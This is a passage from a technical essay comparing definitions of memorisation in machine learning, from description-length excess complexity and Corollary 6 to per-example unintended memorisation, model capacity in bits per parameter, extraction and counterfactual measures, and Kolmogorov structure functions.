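Later work uses "memorisation" and "overtraining" differently. *Extending Parsimonious Bayesian Inference* (Duersch, 2023), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, uses "over-training" for optimisation that puts excessive information into the parameters in return for small improvements on the training data. This matches the 2021 definition of memorisation. *Projective Integral Updates for High-Dimensional Variational Inference* (Duersch, 2023) describes a recommendation model's "extreme susceptibility to memorization". It cites validation results that deteriorated as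 soon as a second pass over the data began, which is overtraining in the 2021 terms.

### Corollary 6

The formal version compares a learner's belief with the best one available. Write χ(q) for the model complexity of a belief q about parameters and descriptions:

χ(q) = D(q(θ, ψ)‖p(θ, ψ)).

This is inference information plus description information. A real learner can consider only some beliefs, which make up its feasible set F. Let q* now stand for the belief in F with the highest value of ω, the objective that subtracts model complexity from prediction information. Averaging the predictions of its models gives the actual labels y* the probability

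q*(y*) = E_q* p(y* | θ).

Corollary 6 of *Parsimonious Inference* states that every belief q in F satisfies

χ(q) − χ(q*) ≥ E_q log(p(y* | θ)/q*(y*)).

The right-hand side is the number of bits that q saves on the training labels compared with the averaged predictions of q*. To fit the labels better than the optimum does, a learner must therefore add at least that many bits of complexity.

The proof takes two steps. Since q* has the highest ω in the feasible set,

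E_q* log(p(y* | θ)/p0(y*)) − χ(q*) ≥ E_q log(p(y* | θ)/p0(y*)) − χ(q).

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Replacing the first term by log(q*(y*)/p0(y*)) therefore cannot decrease the left-hand side, so the inequality still holds. The baseline p0 cancels, and rearranging gives the corollary.

Duersch and Catanach describe the result as requiring a "still greater" increase in complexity, though the inequality also allows equality. The first step alone gives a tighter bound, which compares the average number of bits saved under each belief. Applying Jensen's inequality loosens this bound but puts it in terms of the predictions the learner would actually make.

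### The same split with more data

Suppose the ten cases in the leaf have two features instead of one, each scaled from 0 to 1. The first feature is below one half for the nine A's and above it for the B. Naming the feature adds one bit to the number of bits needed earlier for the split, so the description grows from 1 bit to 6. Any other threshold would take at least one bit more.

| Tree | Prediction information | Inference information | Description information | ω |
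|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 4.61 | 1.39 | 1 | 2.22 |
| Split at one half | 7.98 | 2.30 | 6 | −0.32 |

The split raises prediction information by 3.37 bits and model complexity by 5.91. It still saves a net 2.46 bits on the labels, but it lengthens the tree's description by 5 bits, for an overall loss of 2.54 bits. If the learner must choose between these two trees, the single leaf is q* and the split memorises. Corollary 6 guarantees that the split adds at least 3.16 bits of complexity, well below the 5.91 it adds here.

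The clean split of 90 A's from 10 B's is still justified when describing the split takes this many bits, but far fewer cases would be enough to justify it. With 18 A's and 2 B's, the saving is already 6.13 bits.

The tree's structure is the same each time, so whether a split memorises depends on the evidence for it as well as on its form. If the source produces only B's above one half, the ten-case split will predict new cases well, but it still counts as memorisation because ten cases are too few to establish the rule. Conversely, a misleading sample can justify a split that makes predictions on new data worse.

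The number of features also matters, because naming one of k features takes log k bits. With 18 A's and 2 B's, the split is worthwhile only if there are at most four features to choose from. This penalty is sensible because having more features makes it more likely that one of them will separate the labels by accident.

A conventional decision tree has no such penalty. In the standard procedure that Duersch and Catanach describe, each split is chosen to reduce the entropy of the labels as much as possible, and splitting continues until every leaf contains a single label. For the ten cases, the split reduces the entropy by 4.69 bits, and the procedure does not subtract the bits needed to describe the split. The tree predicts A with certainty on one side and B with certainty on the other. With a flat prior in each leaf, these probabilities would be 10/11 and 2/3.

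### Polynomials with and without the complexity penalty

In their own polynomial method, Duersch and Catanach encoded each polynomial as a symbol for its degree and a binary fraction q between 0 and 1 for each coefficient. The coefficient's value is tan(π(q − 1/2)), so the shortest fraction, 1/2, gives 0. The next two, 1/4 and 3/4, give −1 and 1, and longer fractions give values between and beyond these. The experiments allowed 31 values per coefficient. A sampler then moved through the possible polynomials, favouring those with a high posterior probability.

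The comparison method was a stronger form of the leave-one-out training used in the first experiment. It trained a full set of models for each degree up to 20 and kept the set that best predicted the held-back points. It had some success finding simpler curves, but the single most probable polynomial under the parsimony hyperprior was consistently simpler. An average over 50 sampled polynomials also became more uncertain away from the data, as an extrapolation should.

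To test the role of the penalty more directly, Duersch and Catanach kept the data and the sampler but replaced the parsimony hyperprior with a uniform one, so that long descriptions were as probable as short ones. The sampled polynomials had much longer descriptions. Some fitted the labels better than the most probable polynomial under the original hyperprior, but by less than their extra description length, which is the case Corollary 6 describes.

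The polynomial with the highest likelihood memorised the most, and its curve followed the data closely. Averaging the samples made the predictions less certain but did not remove the unnecessary complexity. Keeping many explanations is therefore not enough to prevent memorisation if the prior does not favour simple ones.

### Decision trees on one to a hundred samples

In their first set of tree experiments, Duersch and Catanach used a source that divides the plane into regions with one label each. One of the two labels is much rarer than the other. They trained on 1, 25 and 100 samples, and compared a conventional tree and a conventional forest of 1,000 trees with their own versions of each. They could not sample exactly from the posterior over trees, because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Their algorithm instead judged each split as if it were the last, then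 reweighted the finished trees to correct for this.

Even the set of 25 samples contained no blue labels. The conventional methods were still completely certain of their predictions in regions without data, while the parsimonious forest became less certain farther from the samples. Blue labels first appeared in the set of 100. In a second series of experiments, either label could occur anywhere, though red was more common on the left and blue on the right. The conventional trees quickly grew more complex as data were added and made confident predictions around isolated points, while the parsimonious trees stayed simple and became confident only gradually.

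In these comparisons, the parsimonious trees differ from the conventional ones both in penalising long descriptions and in putting a flat prior on the label probabilities in each leaf. With two possible labels and one example in a leaf, that prior gives the observed label a probability of 2/3, while the conventional tree gives it 1. Some of the extra caution would therefore appear even without the length penalty. The polynomial experiment with the uniform hyperprior is better evidence for the penalty because it changes nothing else.

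All of these test problems are small and synthetic, and none involves a neural network.

### Attempts with neural networks

In *Discretized Posterior Approximation in High Dimensions*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) make the most direct attempt to apply the method to networks. They treat a network as an interpreter and its weights as the description. Each weight can take one of 31 values. The shortest code stands for zero, the midpoint of a bell curve. Each further bit selects one half of the remaining probability and moves the value to the midpoint of that half, so the first of these bits gives about −0.67 or 0.67. The longest codes are four bits longer than the code for zero.

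The paper aims to replace the common practice of penalising squared weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior over continuous values. It argues that a network trained that way may still memorise, because the prior is spread so thinly over many dimensions that narrowing it to the networks that fit the data creates a great deal of inference information.

They trained a network with 1,114 weights to classify 200 images of handwritten digits. Averaging the predictions of 120 training runs gave better accuracy and lower loss on unseen images than any single run. In one comparison, their method also beat ordinary gradient descent with tuned settings. But each pass over the data took much more computation, and the quality of the runs varied widely. They called for tests in other settings.

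The code lengths limit how many non-zero weights this network can usefully have. Against a uniform baseline, the labels of 200 images provide at most 200 × log₂ 10 = 664 bits of prediction information. A network whose weights are all zero gives every digit the same probability and so gains none. Each non-zero weight adds at least one bit to the network's description. A single network can therefore do better than the all-zero one only if at most 664 of its 1,114 weights are non-zero, and fewer if some need longer codes. Duersch and Catanach report accuracy and loss rather than code lengths, so it is unclear whether their trained networks stayed within this limit.

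The project behind the 2023 report started from the related difficulty that a network with few non-zero weights must still be expressive enough to make varied predictions, and that gradient-based training must be able to find it. Duersch regards structured sparsification, which drives most weights to zero and keeps the rest in an orderly arrangement, as the most efficient way to suppress complexity. It also reduces computation and storage.

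As part of the project, Duersch, Catanach and Das (2022) redesigned the network's units in *Adaptive n-ary Activation Functions for Probabilistic Boolean Logic*, giving each unit a trainable truth table over n inputs. A single layer can then learn the exclusive or (the parity rule for two digits) or a conditional of the form "if c then p, else q". The tables are stored so that an unused input contributes only zeros. This links sparsity to logical simplicity, though not always as expected, since the exclusive or needs one non-zero entry and the ordinary "and" needs four.

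These units learned random truth functions of up to six inputs with almost perfect accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, three-input units did better on average than four-input units, even though four-input units can represent everything three-input units can. Duersch and colleagues took this as a sign that training does not yet exploit sparsity properly. Until it does, they considered a fair comparison with other activation functions "somewhat premature".

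Duersch also studied variational training, which learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. The training objective is the evidence lower bound, which applies the theory's trade-off between prediction and inference information within a fixed architecture. The method reached a perplexity of 8.89 on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of English text, against 42.12 for the widely used optimiser Adam (lower is better). On a recommendation model with 540 million parameters, its best accuracy was 79.173%, barely above the 79.167% reported for another method.

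Duersch set the limits on the standard deviations by trying several values and keeping those that worked well. This tuning, which the original theory was meant to avoid, partly determined how much information each weight could hold. Duersch also reports the results as loss, accuracy and perplexity, so they do not show whether the networks memorised less in the sense of Corollary 6.

### How much the prior decides

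The proof of Corollary 6 uses only a prior, a feasible set and a belief that is optimal within that set, so the inequality holds for any prior, not just the parsimony hyperprior. Under the uniform hyperprior, every polynomial has the same description length, so the best single choice is the one with the highest likelihood. This is the same curve that memorises most under the parsimony hyperprior. No other polynomial fits the labels better, so none memorises under the uniform hyperprior.

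The ten-case split can be cleared of memorisation in the same way. Suppose an interpreter recognises only two trees, the single leaf and this split, and gives each a one-bit code. The split then has an ω of 4.68 bits and the leaf 2.22, so the leaf falls short instead. The inequality does not determine which of the two codes is the right one to use.

Duersch and Catanach would accept much of this. In *Parsimonious Inference, Information-Theoretic Foundations for a Complete Theory of Machine Learning*, Duersch, Catanach and Gu (2020) trace memorisation to the difficulty of justifying prior beliefs about abstract models. They address that difficulty with the parsimony hyperprior, and they also allow genuine outside knowledge, such as physical laws or earlier data, to shape the code. An engineer who had good reason to expect a change at one half before seeing the ten cases could justifiably use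 the shorter description. For codes designed around the answer, they propose also counting the length of the interpreter, measured in a common language.

The choice among ordinary codes made little difference in the polynomial experiment. Four ways of encoding the integers gave values of ω between 101.9 and 104.8 bits on the same data. A difference of 2.9 bits is small relative to the total, but it would be enough to reverse the verdict on the ten-case split, which fell short by 2.54 bits. The definition is therefore robust to the choice of code only when the evidence is strong, as with the 90 A's and 10 B's. Close results are more likely with small datasets, which the theory was designed for.

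### Restricted choices and whole models

Whether a model counts as memorising also depends on the feasible set. If the learner could not choose the single leaf, the ten-case split might be the best tree available, and Corollary 6 would not show that it memorises. Adding a better alternative to the set can make a previously optimal model count as memorising, even though the model and the data are unchanged.

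Duersch and Catanach argue that the restriction is unavoidable because no learner can examine every program, and that their objective at least allows different restrictions to be compared in the same units. They add that leaving out long descriptions does little harm, since the hyperprior gives them very little weight. This argument does not apply to short descriptions that a learner leaves out because they are hard to find. These may carry a great deal of weight, and omitting them can make a needlessly complex model look optimal.

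As a result, it is easier to show that a model memorises than to show that it does not. One simpler model is enough to show memorisation, provided that the complexity saved exceeds the prediction information lost. Ruling out memorisation would require knowing that no such model exists.

The definition compares whole models, so it does not identify which training examples a model has memorised. In the ten-case split, the B accounts for 2.19 of the 3.37 bits of added prediction information. The other 1.18 bits come from the nine A's, which the tree predicts more confidently once the B is out of their leaf. Prediction information can be divided this way because it is a sum over the labels, but the 5.91 bits of added complexity describe a branch, a threshold and two leaves that serve all ten cases, so they cannot be attributed to individual labels.

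## Memorisation as information about individual training examples

Even if a model's complexity cannot be divided among its training examples, we can still ask how much the finished model reveals about each one. Questions about privacy and copyright usually take this form, because they concern a particular record or text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines unintended memorisation as the number of bits that a model saves in describing an example, beyond those that knowledge of the data source would have saved.

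### Information beyond the source

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, supply the statistical version of this idea. A source P is drawn at random from a known family, P generates a dataset X, and a learner turns X into a model M. For an observer who already knows P, the remaining uncertainty about X is its entropy H(X | P). Seeing M reduces that uncertainty by

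I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P).

This conditional mutual information is the amount that M memorises about X. It includes noise and irrelevant details but excludes whatever follows from the source. Brown and colleagues use it to prove that, on some tasks, every sufficiently accurate learner must memorise. The result holds only if the learner does not know the source P. A learner that knew P could ignore the data and output the best predictor for P, so the mutual information would be zero.

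Suppose that 1,000 known inputs are labelled by coin tosses. An observer who knows this still has 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the labels, and a lookup table that stores them removes all of it. If the labels follow the parity rule instead, an observer who knows the rule has no uncertainty, so a lookup table of the labels memorises nothing. Duersch and Catanach's definition would count this second table as memorisation, because it is much longer than the rule and predicts the training labels no better. The two definitions therefore give different results for a model that stores, item by item, data that a known rule could have produced.

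Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto had already isolated a similar quantity in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), where they call it overfitting. They split the cross-entropy loss, which is the average number of bits a network needs to encode the training labels, into four terms:

loss = H(y | x, θ) + I(θ; y | x, w) + D(p‖q) − I(y; w | x, θ).

Here x and y are the training inputs and labels, w is the network's weights and θ describes the true source. The first term is the label noise that remains even when θ is known. The second is the information about the source that the weights fail to capture. The third, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss when the output probabilities q differ from p, the best predictions the weights would allow. The last is the information that the weights hold about the labels beyond what θ supplies. This term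 is subtracted, so training can lower the loss by increasing that information. If the labels are 1,000 fair coin tosses, the first term is 1,000 bits, and a network can reach zero loss only by storing all 1,000 bits in its weights.

Achille and Soatto propose to limit this term by penalising the total information in the weights. That penalty is closely related to inference information. Averaged over possible datasets, the divergence between the posterior and the prior over the weights is at least I(X; M | P), where M denotes the weights. A learner with little inference information on average therefore cannot memorise much in Brown and colleagues' sense. A learner that memorises little can still have a lot of inference information, because its weights may also carry a great deal of information about the source.

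### One model and one example

Someone who wants to audit a language model has one model, one dataset and perhaps one text in question. Estimating the mutual information directly would mean training many models on many datasets, and the result would still be an average. For this reason Morris and colleagues replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to individual strings. If M is the trained model, R a reference model that stands in for the true source, and x a training example, the unintended memorisation of x is

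K(x | R) − K(x | R, M).

The shortest program for x can use only the reference model in the first term, but can use both models in the second. Morris and colleagues prove that, for examples drawn from the source, the average difference between the terms agrees with the entropy version up to a constant.

They illustrate the role of the reference with a training example that contains the question of what 2^100 is and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. The answer has 31 digits, which would take 31 × log₂ 10 ≈ 103 bits to encode if each digit were equally likely. A trained model that gives the answer with near certainty saves almost all of these bits. But a reference model that can do arithmetic saves them too, so the trained model's unintended memorisation is close to zero.

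This holds whether the trained model calculates the answer or has stored its digits, because unintended memorisation measures what a model reveals beyond the reference. Two models with very different internal procedures can reveal the same amount.

### From complexities to probabilities

Nobody can compute the two complexities exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate them with code lengths. The estimate for K(x | R) is log(1/p_R(x)), where p_R(x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the text x. A program with access to both models can use whichever gives the shorter code, so the estimate for K(x | R, M) is

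min[log(1/p_R(x)), log(1/p_M(x))].

Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives

memorised bits = max[0, log(p_M(x)/p_R(x))].

If a sentence takes 60 bits under the reference model and 20 under the trained model, the trained model makes it 2^40 times as probable, and the estimate is 40 bits. If the sentence takes 75 bits under the trained model, the program uses the reference code instead and the estimate is zero.

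Prediction information has the same logarithmic form, but with a fixed baseline instead of the reference. This matters for ordinary text because a model would save many bits relative to a uniform baseline on nearly every English sentence, simply by having learned English.

### Random strings and the capacity of a model

Morris and colleagues removed generalisation by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units in which a language model reads text, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a sequence under the true source therefore takes exactly 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model can encode a training sequence in fewer bits, it must have stored information about that sequence.

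The models were GPT-style transformers, networks that predict each token from the ones before it, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity and found that it was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 of the random sequences.

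Models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when the parameters were in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 bits when they were in a 32-bit format. Doubling the space for each parameter raised the stored information by only 9%, so most of the extra bits held no information about the data.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, reproduced the figure with the same kind of random sequence. A model with 2.2 million parameters, all of them retrained, stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the amount was still rising slowly. Capacity in this sense is the amount a training procedure stores, which can be less than the most the weights could hold.

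Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on the same small model. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71, because the fixed scale of the outputs capped every token's probability at about 2%. Adding a single trainable number to rescale the outputs raised this to 3.23. Bits per parameter is therefore a poor guide to capacity when something else in the network limits what the adapter can store.

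Other experiments gave lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same approach to small transformers trained on random labels and measured 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random binary sequences of 100 bits, some shown far more often than others. They also found that capacity grew in proportion to model size, at about 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter.

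Part of the difference may come from how Nguyen and colleagues count memorised bits. They count 100 bits for each sequence that the model predicts with at least 90% accuracy, and none for the others. This is too many for a sequence with exactly 90 bits right, because identifying the ten errors takes another 44 bits. But the method also leaves out any information the model has stored about sequences it has only partly learned.

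Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the claim that capacity grows in proportion to size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, they trained one-layer transformers on random facts, such as a made-up capital for each made-up country, and searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier work to short training and limited tuning. For example, when the number of training steps is fixed, the model sees each item in a larger dataset less often.

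Their result depends on which parameters one counts. The largest experiment had 49,920 facts, each naming one of 16,640 entities, which comes to about 700,000 bits. The network had 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each entity and relation. Counting only those parameters gives about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The table held 99% of all parameters, and including it gives about 2.2 bits per parameter. This figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 across their six largest datasets, so the total parameter count grew almost in proportion to the information.

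| Experiment | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Bits saved | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random tokens | Bits saved | 3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues, six largest datasets | Random facts | Perfect recall of every fact | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | Sequences with 90% accuracy | about 0.5 to 1 |

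Proportional growth is thus better established than the constant of 3.6, which varies with the architecture, the training and the form of the data, even when the data contain no regularity to learn.

### From random strings to web text

Morris and colleagues then trained small models on sequences from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, after removing duplicates. They used a large model trained on a much wider sample of the same text as the reference. Total unintended memorisation again rose at first, as the small models fit their few training texts better than the reference did. With more data it fell, because the small models began to learn general patterns and could no longer match the reference on an average text. The texts they memorised most tended to contain rare words.

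The models' predictions on unseen text got worse as the training set grew towards the models' capacity, then improved as it grew beyond it. This pattern is called double descent. The turning point came roughly where the dataset's size in bits passed the capacity measured on random strings. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot store every example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

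The 2025 version of the paper describes this transition as the start of "grokking", a term for generalisation that begins long after a model has fitted its training data. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the word from its abstract but keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits and the description of models as memorising until their capacity fills.

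Song and Ye's experiments are evidence against treating that as a general law. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible questions as training data. For the prime 113, storing the 6,328 training answers as if they were random would take about 43,300 bits. Some models generalised without memorising first, even though they had more than enough capacity to store their training set. Delayed generalisation first appeared at about the model size where fitting random labels became faster than learning the rule. Spare capacity makes memorisation possible, but whether a model memorises or generalises first depends on how quickly training finds each solution.

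Morris and colleagues also tested extraction on web text, giving a model the opening of a training text and checking whether it reproduced the continuation exactly. With 32-token openings and very small training sets, they could extract every sequence. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost the same rate as for texts the model had never seen. Generalisation was therefore enough to explain the successful extractions for large training sets without duplicates.

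Their last experiment concerned membership inference, where an attacker guesses from a model's loss on a text whether the text was in the training data. Using small models, they fitted a curve relating the attacker's success to the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. They then used the curve to choose training sets for models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured success by the F1 score, for which 0.5 corresponds to guessing. Where the curve predicted 0.55 or 0.95, the observed scores were within about 0.03 of the prediction. Where it predicted 0.75, they were 0.66 for the smaller model and 0.71 for the larger. The curve is steepest near 0.75, so a small error in the ratio produces a large error in the score.

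The curve predicts scores close to guessing for modern language models. A model that stores 3.6 bits in each of its 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. But a model doesn't have to spread its storage evenly, and a book that appears many times in the training data can take up far more than an average share. Nguyen and colleagues point to findings that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book from a short prompt.

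### How much the reference decides

The reference is exact for random strings, but for web text it is another trained model, and its weaknesses affect how many bits are counted as memorised. If the reference in the 2^100 example could not do arithmetic, a model that had learned arithmetic from other examples would appear to have memorised up to 103 bits of the answer.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives the general relationship. On fresh text from a source q, the average of log(p_M(x)/p_R(x)) is

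D(q‖p_R) − D(q‖p_M).

This is positive whenever the trained model is closer to the source than the reference is, even though neither was trained on the text. The trained model may therefore assign a text a higher probability than the reference does because it models the language better, because it was trained on that text, or both.

Replacing negative values with zero also distorts the estimates. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but one needs 10 fewer bits than the other on half of the unseen texts and 10 more on the rest. The average difference is zero, but the average estimate is 5 bits. The estimate can also be too low when the model is weaker than the reference. Suppose a small model would have needed 90 bits for a text it had not seen, and needs 70 after training on it. Training has saved 20 bits, but if the reference needs 60, the estimate is zero. This may explain some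 of the decline in measured unintended memorisation on large web datasets, where the small models predict less well than the reference.

Tan and colleagues address the problem by using unseen examples of the same task as a control. They trained an adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions and measured how many bits it saved in encoding the answers, compared with the model before training. They then subtracted the savings on 2,000 unseen additions, which left 215 bits. Adapters trained on a third set of additions showed a difference of 22 bits between the same two groups, so about 193 bits are specific to the training examples, or a tenth of a bit each. This method separates learning to add from storing sums, but it works only for a set of comparable examples and can't measure memorisation of a single one.

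### Code lengths and sums over examples

Even with a perfect reference, a probability gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, because there may be a shorter program that uses the model in some other way. The estimator subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

The estimate can be too high or too low. In the 60-bit example, there might be a way to describe the sentence in only 30 bits using the reference. If the trained model's 20 bits cannot be improved, the true figure is then 10 bits instead of 40. The estimate can be too low if a model stores a text but produces it only after a certain password. Without the password, the model might give the text no more probability than the reference does, so the estimate would be zero, even though a short program containing the password could recover the full text from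 the model.

This objection mostly does not apply to the random-string experiments. In those experiments the first code length is correct on average, so any excess in the second can only make the estimate too low. A program that chooses between two codes needs one extra bit to record its choice, but one bit in 704 is negligible. Tan and colleagues also checked sequences that the models had not seen and found less than 0.25 memorised bits in each. The measured capacities are therefore sound lower bounds on the information stored.

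Adding up the memorised bits for each example can also miss information that a model holds about several examples jointly. Suppose two training examples are independent coin tosses and the model stores only whether they match. A match or mismatch gives no information about either toss alone, so each has zero memorised bits, but it removes one bit of uncertainty about the pair. Morris and colleagues prove that for independent examples the sum of the individual amounts never exceeds the total for the dataset, which never exceeds the information in the model.

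That result requires independence. If a dataset contains the same 100-bit string twice, a model can store it once and save 100 bits on each copy. The savings would then sum to 200 bits, although the dataset contains only 100 bits of information. This is one reason to remove duplicates before measuring.

### Extraction, compression and counterfactual definitions

Much of the research on language models defines memorisation by extraction instead. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, counts a text as memorised if the model reproduces it word for word when given the tokens that preceded it in the training data. They found that the share of extractable text grows with the size of the model, the number of times the text appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. Extraction shows what a user could obtain, and it requires no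 reference model. But the definition also counts text that the model could have produced without seeing it, such as the answer to "2^100 =" if the model can calculate.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) corrects for part of this by comparing the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after other openings from the dataset. A stock phrase no longer counts as memorised, because it is likely after many openings. The 2^100 answer still does, whether the model calculates or recites it, because it is likely after the right question and very unlikely after others.

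*Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite failure, in which a model reveals information about its training data but an attacker cannot use it to extract the examples. A dataset has n rows of d random bits. Each row is split into pairs of neighbouring bits, and the "model" publishes only whether the two bits in each pair differ. This reveals nd/2 bits of information about the dataset, but each individual bit remains as uncertain as before, and no attacker can correctly guess noticeably more than half of any row.

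With 100 rows of 1,000 bits, the Kolmogorov version would give about 493 memorised bits for each row, which is the 500 bits from the published pairs minus about 7 to specify the row they belong to. Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether this counts as memorisation. They also show that an attacker's prior knowledge matters. An attacker with a longer list of candidate rows could check each one against the published pairs and identify the members of the dataset almost without error, even though the pairs alone could not have produced a row.

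A third approach, the adversarial compression ratio of Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues, uses the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text. The text counts as memorised if it has more tokens than that prompt. Ordinary extraction prompts the model with the text's original opening, whereas this test allows any prompt shorter than the text, which rules out prompts that simply contain it. The length of the shortest prompt resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with the language model as the machine and the prompt as the program. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it does not distinguish stored text from computed text, so the digits of 2^100 would count as memorised if a shorter request produced them. The shortest prompt is also hard to find, so a failed search does not show that no prompt shorter than the text exists.

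Counterfactual definitions measure how much a model's performance on a text depends on training on that text. One trains many models on random subsets of the data and compares the average performance of models trained with the text and models trained without it. If performance means log-probability, the difference is much like Morris and colleagues' estimate before negative values are set to zero, with the models trained without the text as the reference. These reference models share the trained model's architecture and general ability, which removes most of the distortion from a reference that is too strong or too weak. In the 2^100 case, models that learned arithmetic from other examples would do equally well without training on the answer, so the difference would be close to zero.

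The counterfactual measure requires training many models, and its result describes a training procedure on average, not one finished model. It can also miss memorised text that has near-copies in the data. If a private letter appears twice in slightly different forms, removing one version changes little, because the other still teaches the model almost the whole text. The measure would then be close to zero for both versions, but comparison with a reference model trained on neither would show that the model had stored the letter.

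## Noise, rare facts and pseudorandom data as test cases

Excess complexity compares a model with the best alternative available to the learner, and unintended memorisation compares it with a reference model of the source. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a method that needs neither comparison. It divides the information in the data into structure and noise, so we can ask how much of the noise a model contains.

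### The structure function

A record of planetary positions reflects the laws of gravity, but it also contains a great deal of accidental detail. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, use an example of this kind to explain what Kolmogorov wanted to separate. They take a model of a string x to be any finite set S of strings that includes x. A two-part code describes S in K(S) bits and then picks out x from the members of S in log|S| bits. The structure function,

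h_x(α) = min {log|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α},

is the smallest number of bits that the second part can take when the model may use at most α bits. Models that are probability distributions give the same results, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the length of x.

Suppose a noisy channel flips 100 randomly chosen labels out of the 1,000 in the parity table. The inputs are known, the parity rule takes 112 bits as before, and the number of exceptions takes another 10 bits. A model that allows any labels takes 20 bits, the same as the coin hypothesis earlier.

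| Model of the label column | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 labels | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Parity with exactly 100 exceptions | 122 | 464 | 586 |
| The same, with the exceptions in the first 500 rows listed | 356 | 230 | 586 |
| The same, with all the exceptions listed | 586 | 0 | 586 |

Adding the parity rule lengthens the model by 102 bits and shortens the second part by 536. After that, each bit added to the model shortens the second part by only one bit, because the only thing left to describe is which rows the channel flipped. The total cannot fall below K(x) by more than a constant, and for almost every choice of flipped rows K(x) is close to 586 bits. A model that reaches this minimum is a sufficient statistic. The one with the smallest K(S) is the minimal sufficient statistic, which here is parity with 100 exceptions.

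The model that lists every exception fits all the training labels but predicts new rows no better than the parity rule. Its extra 464 bits encode only noise. Both models give a total length of 586 bits, so total length cannot distinguish them. Preferring the smallest sufficient model keeps the noise in the data part of the code. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the minimal sufficient statistic as capturing all the non-accidental structure in the data, and shows that choosing this model amounts to Bayesian selection with a universal prior.

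A model can also leave out structure. The randomness deficiency of x in S is log|S| − K(x | S), the number of bits by which x is easier to specify than a typical member of S. The noisy parity column has a deficiency of more than 400 bits in the set of all columns of 1,000 labels. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at each level of complexity, the model with the shortest two-part code also has the smallest deficiency, up to logarithmic terms. The result holds for every string, even if the true source is not among the models.

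In this theory, a good model fits the data but may not be the true source. If 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all came up zero, Vereshchagin and Vitányi would count the fair coin as a bad model of the result. A program that prints 100,000 zeros would contain no noise, yet the program's unintended memorisation would be 100,000 bits if the fair coin's probabilities were used as the reference.

Unlimited computing power creates a problem for the definition. Suppose a long column of labels follows a million-bit rule that runs quickly. The set of all columns that some million-bit program can produce within a billion steps has a very short description, and specifying one member takes about a million bits. This set is therefore also a sufficient statistic, with a far shorter description than the rule, so the minimal sufficient statistic would leave the rule in the data part along with the noise. To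 avoid this, the comparisons that follow include only models whose descriptions contain the rule explicitly.

### Random labels and a true rule with little evidence

If 1,000 labels are set by coin tosses, a lookup table of them has 1,000 bits of unintended memorisation, as before, and all of these bits are also noise in Kolmogorov's sense. Neural networks readily store such labels. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites the finding that standard training reaches over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even when all the labels are random.

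The stored labels take as many bits as they save, so the table also has excess complexity if its reading routine takes more than the coin's 20 bits. A network usually stores labels less compactly. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.5 bits per 16-bit parameter. At that rate, storing 1,000 bits takes about 285 parameters, which take about 4,600 bits to write out in full. The excess then comes more from inefficient storage than from the randomness of the labels.

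If the labels follow parity without noise but the learner has seen only 50 rows, the parity rule has excess complexity, like the ten-case split, even though it will predict every future row correctly. Compared with the coin, it adds 92 bits of complexity to save 50 bits in describing the labels. The structure function gives the same result, because the rule is longer than a plain description of the 50 labels. Once the learner has seen 93 rows, both criteria justify the rule.

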